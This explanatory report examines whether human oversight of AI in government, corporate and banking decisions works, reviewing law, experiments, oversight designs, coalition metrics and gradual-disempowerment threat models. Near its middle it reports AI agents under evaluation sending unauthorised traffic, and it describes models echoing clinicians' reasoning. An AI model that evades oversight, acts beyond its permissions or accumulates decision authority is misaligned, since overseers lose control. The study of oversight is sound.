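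The standard is low, however. Under another judgment, *Plantagenet Alliance*, a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made, even if more questions would have been sensible. A minister who asks nothing therefore runs some legal risk, but one who asks two questions and gets a confident two-page answer is probably safe, even if the system wrote it. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, has suggested that courts review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights, while Huq thinks the existing test can adapt. This won't be settled until a court has to decide. Local Government Lawyer reported that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has taken on a project on automated decisions in the public sector.

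Proof is also difficult. Sales notes that judges in these cases don't normally hear witnesses or order the government to hand over documents, relying instead on its duty to be candid. A challenger who suspects that the minister never read the plan can therefore rarely question her about it.

### Twelve minutes for a regulation

American law also reaches policy decisions. Courts can strike down a federal regulation if the agency's reasoning was "arbitrary" or "capricious". Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* applies this standard to a 2025 plan by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to use AI in rescinding half of all federal regulations. The plan allotted 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment.

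Ascher and Lewis argue that rubber-stamping on this scale would probably be unlawful. The agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model and why it trusted the output, as it already must for mathematical models. It would also have to consider the significant comments. A federal appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach this duty. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and leave open what happens when people do a moderate amount of work on an AI draft, which is the more likely case.

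American judges are also reluctant to check whether the official thought about the decision. In 1936 the Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* that "the one who decides must hear". But when the dispute returned in 1941, the Court held that the challengers should not have been allowed to question the secretary of agriculture about how closely he had studied the record. Courts mostly judge the written explanation instead, which a language model can write well.

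### How far directors may rely on AI

Company law applies directly to strategic decisions, because directors owe the same duties when deciding on a merger or factory closure as they do in any other decision. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, directors must be natural persons. A statute protects them when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or on any other "person" whom they reasonably believe to be an expert and whom the company chose with reasonable care.

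An AI model is probably not a person in this sense, so a board that asks a chatbot whether to approve a merger probably has weaker legal protection than one that gets the same analysis from its finance director. Boards therefore have a reason to have a human adopt the model's work as her own. This may lead her to check it, or it may just give the company someone to blame if the work is wrong.

Courts have punished directors for extreme haste. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the company's sale after two hours' discussion, relying mostly on a 20-minute talk. But Delaware soon let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many have done so.

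British directors have statutory duties to exercise independent judgment and to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. They can take advice from anyone or anything, but they can't let it decide for them. A 2011 Australian case about the property group Centro shows how demanding such duties can be. Its directors had approved accounts that misclassified well over a billion Australian dollars of short-term debt. They had relied on managers and outside auditors, and they had a great deal to read. The judge held that they still had to read and understand the accounts themselves, and observed that a board can control how much information it receives. The same reasoning could apply to a board that lets an AI system send it 900 pages before every meeting.

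| Rule | In force now? | Does it reach policy or strategy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | No, only decisions about individuals |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From December 2027 at the earliest | Rarely |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Yes | No, only decisions about individuals |
| UK duty to inquire and limits on delegation | Yes | Yes, with a low standard |
| US review of federal regulations | Yes | Yes, mostly on the written record |
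| Directors' duties | Yes | Yes, though damages are often excluded |

The most detailed rules about what the human must do thus apply mostly to the smallest decisions, and the rules that cover the largest decisions were written on the assumption that advisers would be human.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight of them can do harm. In 2022 he examined 41 policies that required it. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials be able to override the system, and others required "meaningful" human input. He objected that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make flawed systems acceptable anyway. An agency can answer complaints about a bad algorithm by noting that a person makes the final decision, and it can blame that person when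 something goes wrong.

Green wanted institutions to do the overseeing instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the task, with evidence that any human oversight it planned would work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't go ahead without democratic approval. In the health ministry's case, the public would debate the budget system, including how it weighs rural access, before anyone bought it.

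Other scholars accept much of his evidence but not all of his conclusion. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that correcting errors is only one of nine roles for a human in the loop. The human might also slow a process down or treat the people it affects with dignity. They argued that lawmakers should decide which role they want the human to fill before judging whether she fills it. Sales makes a related point about the value of being listened to by another person. Johann Laux proposed that same year that oversight be designed on the assumption that overseers will be incompetent or badly motivated, much as democracies assume of politicians. He also distinguished people who correct an AI's decision from people whose involvement is required for a decision to be made at all.

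Laux's distinction limits how far Green's argument applies to high-level decisions. A minister's signature on a budget serves mainly to make it lawful and to give voters someone to remove, and it would do both even if she never caught a mistake. Green's point about legitimacy still fully applies to her, because governments reassure people by saying that "the minister decides". His remedy also has a weakness, since a ministry could use AI to write a persuasive justification and a busy parliament could approve it in an afternoon.

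### What financial regulators prefer

Banks have used automated models for longer than most ministries, and their supervisors have begun to share some of these doubts. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants told the Bank of England in February 2026 that existing controls were under strain as AI moved into banks' core processes. In May, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026), executives of the Bank and of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, said that having people check individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before they had AI.

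These were officials' remarks, not a new rule, and the industry still sees value in keeping a human in the loop. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from June, record that members presented it as one useful feature alongside adversarial testing and auditable records of decisions.

Britain already has a way of doing what the executives suggest. Since 2016 its banks have had to name a senior manager for each important area of the business, and regulators can penalise that manager if something goes wrong there that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent. This gives her a reason to ask how often the system errs across 10,000 loans, which a clerk can't tell from looking at one.

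It also changes a manager's incentives when she decides whether to overrule the system. If she answers for the system's whole record, she can't excuse a bad year by saying that she followed its recommendations. She could still become a crumple zone if the chief executive bought the system over her objections, so the arrangement works only if she can refuse to use the system. Governments have an older version of this rule, in which ministers answer to parliament for everything their departments do, though Britain's education secretary kept his job in 2020.

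## Whether human involvement improves decisions, and which arrangements help

Experiments suggest that people who review an AI system's recommendations often make the overall results worse. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the system helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases that the reviewer overrules. If the system is right 95% of the time, the reviewer has to pick out cases where an error is more than ten times as likely as usual.

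### When people make a good system worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone.

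| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
| --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 |
| Those where people alone beat AI | +0.46 |
| Those where AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text | +0.19 (possibly chance) |

In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as ministers and boards do.

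One group of researchers used the same set-up for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but people with the AI's help reached 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

People working in their own field can't always tell when a problem is too hard for an AI model. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants. About half of them worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it was too hard for GPT-4. Of those without AI, 84% got it right, compared with 71% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts.

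More recent evidence on generative AI shows the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read new studies, and by October it had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, they fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better of the two, people alone or AI alone. This estimate and the earlier one are too imprecise to show that the shortfall has grown. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each step of the agents' work. Many of the models tested are probably well behind today's, because the analysis included only peer-reviewed experiments.

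Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, examined how much people could in principle add to an AI model's accuracy. They gave questions on knowledge, long documents and deception to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people recruited online. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the majority human answer was correct on 49.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfectly assigning each question to the model or the people would have raised accuracy only to about 78%. Assigning questions by confidence raised it to 69.3%. Experts might have added more than these participants.

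A tournament run by Felipe Csaszar and two colleagues comes closer to strategy. They asked AI models, 346 managers and three MBA-trained investors to predict which of 30 live crowdfunding projects would raise more money than others. According to Michigan Ross' *Study Finds AI Outperformed Humans in a Strategic Foresight Tournament*, the best model picked the project that raised more in nearly four of five pairs, and the best human did so in about three of five. Csaszar said that mixing human forecasts with the AI's lowered accuracy. That result came from combining separate forecasts, so it doesn't show what a manager might add by questioning the model.

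Some philosophers conclude from results like these that you should set aside your own reasons when an authority reliably outperforms you, because weighing them against its answer can only lower your accuracy. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this rule for AI because a good average record may not apply to the case at hand, and users may wrongly assume that the system's answer already accounts for what they know.

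### An AI board against six human ones

*Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) describes how researchers at INSEAD and the Wharton School compared six boards of human executives with one of AI chatbots. Each board received the same agenda and discussed the same business problem in a two-hour meeting, which was transcribed. Independent experts and AI assessors then rated each board on decision quality, how practical the decision was, collective learning, participation, use of facts, fairness, depth of discussion and the chair's performance.

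The AI board did better in almost every way. Assessors complained that the human directors kept going over the options without settling on a strategy, and that they made little use of the papers sent out beforehand. The AI directors quoted figures from those papers, reconciled discrepancies and turned their choices into concrete steps. They did worse on the informal and interpersonal aspects of governance.

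This is good evidence that chatbots can hold a more orderly meeting than executives, but much weaker evidence that they would run a company better, because nobody carried out the decisions. A well-argued plan with clear targets can still lose money. Some of the assessment criteria also favour a language model, which always reads the material and never interrupts. AI assessors may rate AI-written arguments more highly, although the human experts reached similar conclusions.

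A simulated meeting also leaves out what happens between meetings. A real director may know that the finance chief exaggerates, or that the head of the German division will resign if the board closes his plant, and she will have to work with both of them afterwards. The comparison had one AI board and no mixed one, so it can't show whether adding AI to a human board would help. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, INSEAD's summary, recommends using AI boards to rehearse discussions and expose blind spots. The organisers don't propose replacing directors.

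### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

The organisers of the crowdfunding tournament could score it because they had set the goal, which was money raised. No such score exists for how much a health budget should favour rural patients. That is a reason for people to choose the goals, but not necessarily to check every plan. However, people often learn what they want only when they see what they would have to give up for it. A minister who has decided to give rural access double weight may change her mind when she sees that the plan would close a maternity ward in the capital.

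Legitimacy is another reason to involve people. People who lose a hospital can vote against the government that closed it, and this matters even if the government chooses slightly worse than a machine would. Few people would give up elections because a forecasting model could pick more competent presidents. But the argument only works if the minister could have refused the machine's plan.

Somebody also has to answer for the result. Bana and Julka (2026) explain in *The rise of AI board members* that directors who use AI remain responsible for how they choose, test and challenge it. A court can make a director, but not a chatbot, pay damages. But a person can answer for a system without approving each of its outputs, as Britain's senior bank managers do.

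The last reason for human review is protection against rare or deliberate failures. Suppose review makes each ordinary decision 2% less valuable, while a disastrous decision does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one does good. If reviewers catch half the disasters, review is worthwhile when more than one decision in 2,500 is disastrous. At that rate, an experiment with 200 questions would probably include no disasters, so average accuracy is a poor measure of this protection.

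Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research human vs AI CEOs* gives some reason to want human involvement. In a simulation of the car industry, AI models beat people on profit and market share but coped badly with unpredictable shocks. Those models are old now, and newer ones may cope better. Valery Yakubovich, who co-led the comparison of boards, also told Stern that one AI mistake can escalate exponentially.

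But human review protects against AI failures only if people notice them. If reviewers catch one disaster in 20 instead of half, disasters have to be ten times as common before review is worthwhile. People also aren't reliably better than AI at detecting deliberate deception. On Xu and colleagues' three sets of deception questions, the human majority scored 83%, 73% and 42%, compared with 82%, 82% and 58% for the model. The case for a human role therefore depends on arrangements that make people better at noticing failures.

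### Deciding before seeing the advice

A minister can write down her own view before she opens the system's budget plan, so that she has something to compare it with. She could just list the five regions she expects to need the most money, with a rough figure for each.

Most evidence on this comes from medicine. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which some doctors saw the AI's opinion before forming their own and others saw it afterwards. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), both groups diagnosed better than doctors using conventional resources, but collaboration was not clearly better than the AI alone.

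Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can also make people stubborn. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first therefore leads people to rely more on their own judgement, which helps only when that judgement is good.

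Having the doctor answer first can also fail if the AI sees her answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult published cases, first alone and then with a simulated doctor's reasoning. The models were told to do their own analysis. After they saw an expert's reasoning, the share of answers with at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 66% to 94%. When the doctor's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 30 points for GPT-4o. Several models that did more reasoning before answering showed no clear drop.

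A doctor who consults such a model may think it has independently confirmed her view when it has partly repeated it. The simplest remedy is to withhold her answer from the AI until it has given its own. Lopez and colleagues also tried telling the AI that the doctor was unsure, which recovered much of the lost accuracy in the three models they tested this on. A minister would find it harder to withhold her view from a system that can read her speeches and emails, because these already show roughly what she thinks.

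Some boards already use AI to check conclusions they have reached themselves. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* describes a board that reached four conclusions and then asked an AI to re-examine them. The AI confirmed three, and the directors reopened the debate on the fourth. Nobody knows whether this improved the decision.

### Independent information and a second AI

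A second opinion adds little if it rests on the same evidence as the first. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats overlapping information as independent. If she reads a ministry's forecast and then gets the same prediction from an AI that used that forecast, she becomes more certain without having learned anything. In this model, when the overlap is large, giving her AI advice is never the best choice, because either she or the AI would do better alone. When the overlap is small, AI advice helps even an imperfect decision-maker, until the AI becomes good enough to do better without her.

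This implies that reviewers should spend their time gathering facts the system lacks rather than rereading its report. A minister, for example, could phone three hospital managers. Bana and Julka note that boards get most of their information from the managers they oversee, and suggest that directors use AI to compare management's papers with public filings and market data. They also describe a study at the Austrian company Giesswein, where AI was most useful for interrupting fixed patterns of thinking and slowing the executives down, though people still had to question its answers.

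Having a second AI from a different developer check the first costs much less than using a second team of economists. The second AI helps most when it disagrees with the first, because people can then examine the points of disagreement. Agreement is less reassuring because both can make the same mistake. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues found on one set of test questions that when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The second AI should therefore work from the original documents without seeing the first one's conclusions. Even then, it will miss facts that none of the documents mention, such as a hospital closure.

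### Goals, limits and exceptions

Some organisations have more decisions than people can review one by one. People can instead set the system's objectives and review its overall performance, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls being "over the loop". Experienced users of programming agents have already moved away from approving every step.

In a common arrangement, people review only the decisions in which the system has low confidence. This works only if the system's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, gets 50 wrong, and passes on the 100 with the lowest confidence. If it is just as confident when it is wrong, people will see only about five of the 50 errors. Xu and colleagues found roughly this problem with GPT-5-mini, whose confidence was similar for right and wrong answers.

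Fixed triggers avoid relying on the system's confidence. A ministry could require human review of any plan that closes an emergency ward or cuts a region's budget by more than 5%. Lange's account of when to withhold trust in an AI suggests further triggers:

- The question lies outside the area where people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or of recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
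- The reviewer has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

All of these need somebody to look for them, and harm that no rule anticipated will still pass through.

How a case is presented to people also matters. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's own. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and accuracy did not clearly improve when the model's preferred answer was wrong. Splitting questions into parts and giving people the doubtful parts helped with some research and reading tasks but not with detecting deception. In *AutoAnalysis*, dividing the work was associated with better results overall, but that comparison can't show that the division caused them.

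An AI can also withhold advice on some decisions. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested this with personal finance decisions in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). When the AI abstained on some questions, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the remaining advice, while others tended to accept less. All the advice was sound, so the experiment can't show whether the self-described experts would also have accepted more bad advice. A minister who is confident in their own expertise might likewise start to trust a system more because it sometimes withholds advice.

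### Planted errors, practice and rotation

Airport security software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert and test them. A ministry could similarly plant errors in draft budgets. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. Students who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but still not completely.

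Planted errors work best where there are many decisions. A minister who catches three of five errors in her only budget of the year might have a true detection rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. Somebody might also forget to remove a planted error. Reviewers may learn to recognise the kinds of error that testers like to plant, such as a misplaced decimal point, but still miss a badly chosen assumption.

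Reviewers who regularly make decisions without AI are meant to keep the skills they need for reviewing. If Mitchell and colleagues are right that overseeing AI weakens the overseer's judgement, people need to do some of the work themselves. Even a short period of manual work may help. In a 1996 flight simulation study by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, participants monitored an automated engine display. Those who did the task by hand for ten minutes detected more of the automation's later failures than those who only monitored it. The study measured attention within a few sessions, so it can't show how much practice would keep an economist competent for ten years.

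The loss from planning without AI depends on how much worse people's unaided plans are. If they are 5% worse and the ministry uses them for four of its 40 regions, its plans will be about half a percent worse overall. It could avoid that loss by comparing the unaided plans with the AI's and then using the AI's. The exercise fails if staff secretly use a chatbot or if managers always choose the four easiest regions.

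Rotation moves reviewers to other work before approval becomes a habit. Klaus Abbink's laboratory experiment on corruption, published in 2004, found that regularly reassigning officials to different bribers significantly reduced bribery. Rotation worked there by breaking up relationships between people, so it may do little about reviewers' trust in software. A newcomer might ask questions that her predecessor had stopped asking, but she also knows less about the hospitals and may rely on the AI more. An official who leaves after two budgets never sees how they turned out. Rotation also doesn't correct the AI's errors.

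### The power to stop

A reviewer who finds an error may still lack the power to act on it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) collects older solutions. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish her for it. Before a rocket launch, the controllers answer "go" or "no-go" in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Stock exchanges halt trading at limits set in advance, so nobody has to make that decision during a panic.

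Rosenbacke and colleagues mainly discuss the companies that develop the most advanced AI, but they want ministries, banks and hospitals to answer the same questions. People keep control, in their account, only under four conditions:

- Authority is the practical power to intervene. The advisory group at Britain's exams regulator lacked it in 2020.
- Information makes the problem visible. On the available accounts, the people who approved the strike on the school in Minab lacked it.
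- Independence makes a challenge credible. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the regulator had let the manufacturer check its own aircraft.
- Accountability means that somebody must explain the decision and that the explanation can have consequences. An AI agent that keeps running after the employee who set it up has left may have nobody in that position.

All four must operate while intervention can still change the result. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents under evaluation. Although they had full access to their own systems, they didn't understand the traffic's wider significance until an audit in July.

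These conditions can conflict. An outside supervisor is more independent than an employee but may depend on the organisation for information. Strict accountability can also make people avoid hard cases, as when a surgeon keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want reviews to judge a decision by how the person made it, given what she knew at the time, rather than by its outcome.

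The paper also calls for proof, from use or testing, that a power to stop works. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. The opposite risk is that people use a stop so often that colleagues start to work around it. The paper argues from history and governance theory, and it acknowledges that theory doesn't establish that the measures it proposes will work.

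### A board approves an acquisition

In an invented example, a company with nine directors is considering buying a rival. Its AI system values the rival at 900 million euros and recommends paying 800 million. The table shows where in the decision each arrangement could be used.

| When | What the board does | Where the evidence comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every year | Makes two small purchases without AI | A flight simulation |
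| Every year | Looks for errors that staff have planted in an old deal's file | A process-control simulation |
| Before the search for targets | Sets goals, a debt limit and triggers for closer review | Programming and test questions |
| Before reading the AI's report | Each director writes down a value and a main worry | Medical diagnosis |
| During the analysis | Two directors gather their own facts; a second AI works from the raw accounts | A theoretical model and test questions |
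| Before the debate | A director who didn't challenge the last deal argues against this one | A bribery experiment |
| Before signing | Any of three independent directors can delay for ten days | Factories, rocket launches and banks |

None of this evidence comes from a controlled test on a binding decision by a company or a state. The boards that INSEAD Knowledge interviewed and the executives at Giesswein made real decisions with AI, but there was no comparison group. The AI board comparison used a strategic question, but it tested AI as a replacement for human directors rather than as an aid to them.

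The directors' notes put the rival's value at between 500 and 850 million euros, with a middle estimate of 650 million. The AI may well be the better forecaster, but the chair can now ask specifically what explains the 250 million gap between its estimate and the directors' middle one. The answer is that the AI's estimate is based on the assumption that the rival will keep its largest customer for ten years. The second AI's estimate of 880 million offers little reassurance, because the accounts it used are based on the same assumption.

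The two directors gathering their own facts then phone the customer and learn that it is inviting bids from other suppliers. If the customer accounts for 30% of the rival's value, losing it would reduce that value to about 630 million. The directors could find this out without being better at valuation than the AI. They couldn't count on the chief executive to tell them because she, like the one in Ferreira and Li's model, might have taken her doubts to a private AI adviser instead of the board.

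The planted errors belong in an old file because a false figure in a live deal could lead a director to approve the wrong price. If the directors find only one of three altered figures, and the two they miss concern debt, the chair knows that a named person needs to check the debt figures in the new file. The small purchases instead let directors practise valuing a company and see within a few years whether they were right.

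Delaying the purchase could also cost the company money, because the seller might find another buyer. If the AI's valuation is correct, the deal is worth 100 million to the company, and a 5% chance of losing it costs 5 million on average. If the rival is really worth 630 million, stopping the purchase saves 170 million. On these figures, a delay is worthwhile if it has more than about a 3% chance of exposing such a mistake. The directors have to use their right to delay before the company signs, because withdrawing afterwards could mean paying the seller compensation.

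## How to measure who decides, and whether authority can be taken back

An organisation that pays for planted errors, independent facts and a right to delay will want to know whether its people have kept any control. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate. *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux published by his employer, the American research organisation RAND, lists it among the trends to watch, along with how much time people have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. The override rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful or useless.

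### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 20 of them wrong. One reviewer reads every file and rejects 26 recommendations, of which 16 are wrong and 10 are sound. Her colleague also rejects 26, but picks them at random. Since 2% of the recommendations are wrong, he catches about half an error on average.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
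| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 16 | About 0.5 |
| Sound recommendations rejected, out of 980 | 10 | About 25.5 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 14 | About 45 |

Without a reviewer, 20 decisions would be wrong. With the careful reviewer there would be six fewer, and with her colleague there would be more than 40.

Tracking the override rate over time doesn't solve the problem, because the rate can fall either when the system improves or when the reviewer becomes less careful. If the supplier improves the system so that only five recommendations are wrong, the careful reviewer might catch four and still reject 10 sound ones. Her override rate falls from 2.6% to 1.4%, although she is as careful as ever. It would also fall to 1.4% if the system didn't change but she grew tired and caught only four of the 20 errors. After review, 11 decisions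 are wrong in the first case and 26 in the second.

An organisation therefore needs to measure both the share of bad recommendations that a reviewer rejects and the share of good ones that she rejects. For the careful reviewer, these are 80% and 1%. For a reviewer who rejects recommendations at random, the two shares are equal no matter how many he rejects, so the gap between them shows whether a reviewer can tell bad recommendations from good ones.

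Calculating either figure requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Planted errors help with the first figure. To find errors that got through, a second team could recheck a sample of approvals, but small samples are weak evidence. If the team thoroughly rechecks 100 of the 974 approvals, it has about an 88% chance of finding an error that the random reviewer missed and a 35% chance of finding one that the careful reviewer missed. Finding no errors therefore wouldn't rule out random reviewing.

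These figures are nearly useless for a minister with one budget a year, because at a rate of 2.6% she would reject a budget about once every 38 years. There is also no set of correct answers to check her priorities against.

### Whether the person made a difference

A more useful test for decisions like hers is whether the outcome would have differed without the person. Override rates are a poor measure of this too. In Romer and Rosenthal's model of take-it-or-leave-it budgets, a proposer who wants to spend 100 asks for 80 because the decider would refuse anything higher. The decider never rejects a proposal, so her override rate is zero, but without her veto the budget would be 100. Conversely, a minister who rejects a plan on Monday and signs a nearly identical one on Tuesday has an override rate of 50% but has changed almost nothing.

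The invented health ministry could test this directly by having the system produce a second budget, using its default settings and none of the minister's instructions, and comparing it with the budget that took effect. Suppose the two differ by 300 million euros out of 6 billion, and officials trace 250 million of the difference to her decision to count rural access double. She has then influenced the budget, even if she approved the final plan without changes.

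The comparison can still give her too much credit. If she decided to favour rural areas after reading a briefing that the same system wrote, some of the 250 million reflects the system's influence on her. Officials would have to ask her where she got the idea, and she might not remember.

### Decisive coalitions

Cabinets and boards decide as groups, so they need a different kind of measurement. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if it could no longer settle the decision after losing any one member.

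Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning which groups can settle decisions
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, meaning how many of their members are humans and how many are AIs

They also identify three ways people can lose power. Human disenfranchisement leaves fewer people in decision-making roles. AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power. With AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

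The example of a small board shows how the metrics change. The board starts with five human directors, and any three of them can pass a motion. The company then gives an AI a sixth seat and requires four votes. Later it gives the AI a veto. Two directors then leave, and the company doesn't replace them. Finally, it lets the AI decide alone while the three remaining directors advise.

| Arrangement | Decisive coalitions | Minimal coalitions | Members in each minimal coalition | Minimal coalitions without the AI |
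| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five humans; three votes needed | 16 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| The AI gets a vote; four needed | 22 | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| The AI also gets a veto | 16 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Two humans leave; three votes needed, including the AI's | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The AI decides alone | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The AI's vote can't help a minority of two directors pass a motion, because together they have only three votes, too few to pass it. The AI can block a motion that the directors support by three to two, which would have passed before the AI had a vote. It would have gained more power by replacing a director. On a board of four humans and an AI, with three votes needed to pass a motion, it could side with two directors to outvote the other two.

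The veto matters much more, because five directors who all agree can no longer pass anything without the AI. The AI belongs to none of the 16 decisive coalitions at the start and to all 16 of those after the veto, so counting the coalitions would miss the change.

Moon and Boudreaux define the end state of this process as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. The last row of the table meets this definition, but so does a jury of 12 people that must be unanimous, because its only minimal coalition is all 12 members. A founder who holds most of a company's votes also meets it. The end state is therefore alarming only if few or none of the coalition's members are human, which the third metric measures.

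### A minimum number of humans

For high-stakes areas like democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of humans in decisive coalitions. The wording of the rule would matter, because a law requiring at least three humans in every decisive coalition would still allow the invented board to give the AI a veto. Every minimal coalition would then consist of the AI and three directors, which meets the requirement.

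A second requirement, that some group of humans can decide without the AI, would close this gap. Together, the two requirements stop an AI from acting without people or blocking their decisions. The board that gives the AI a vote but no veto meets both, since any four directors can outvote the AI.

Neither rule deals with agenda control. Suppose the AI has no seat on the board but picks three of 20 possible acquisitions for the five directors to consider. The first row of the table still describes their vote, with ten all-human minimal coalitions, but none of those coalitions can choose any of the other 17 companies. Boudreaux describes the excluded options as "just not there anymore". A better measure would be how many of the 20 options a group of humans could both bring to a vote and pass. Letting any director add an option would raise that number from three to 20 in principle, though directors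 could add only companies they had heard of.

### Directors who follow the AI's advice

Counting the coalitions that can win a vote measures formal authority but misses the influence of an AI adviser. If all five directors on a board vote as the AI recommends, the board still has ten minimal winning coalitions, each made up of three human directors. Suppose instead that only some directors always follow the AI's advice, and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. The side the AI recommends then wins 50% of the time with no followers, 69% with one, 88% with two and 100% with three.

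Voting records alone can't show which directors are deferring to the AI. A director who agrees with it in 95 of 100 votes may be copying it, or both may usually be right. If she wrote down her view before reading the AI's advice, the chair can check how often she changed it and whether she moved toward the advice or away from it.

The board could also run an exercise on an invented deal. Half the participants would get a file ending in a recommendation to buy, and the other half would get the same facts with a recommendation against buying. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second vote to buy, the recommendation accounts for the 50-point difference. A board of five is too small for this, but a company could include its senior managers.

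Moon and Boudreaux want future evaluations to cover AI that influences outcomes as well as AI that holds votes. In June 2026 Boudreaux said that RAND was developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. An audit of the model alone would miss much of this effect, because one board might question the model's advice while another always followed it.

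### Why lost authority might not come back

An organisation that discovers it has lost control may be unable to recover it. Boudreaux gives three reasons. AIs in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from many connected decisions would be costly and complex. The first reason applies only if AIs have the power to refuse, but the other two could prevent a ministry from taking back control even if it still has the legal right to switch its system off.

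Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to whole societies without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People vote and choose what to buy, and these systems can't function without human work and thought.
2. As AI replaces that work, people lose the influence that came from being needed. A state that lives on taxes on AI profits, for example, has less reason to care what its citizens want.
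3. Competition punishes institutions that slow down to let people decide. *Position*, the conference version of the paper, predicts that "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."
4. Losses in one area make it harder to resist in another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing the laws that would have restrained them.
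5. Elections and parliaments may survive, but the people in them can no longer change much, and the loss becomes effectively irreversible.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a company's directors might keep the right to overrule their AI but be unable to use it without heavy financial losses. In its example, the directors try to change course against the AI's advice, and the share price collapses because the AI had a far better strategy.

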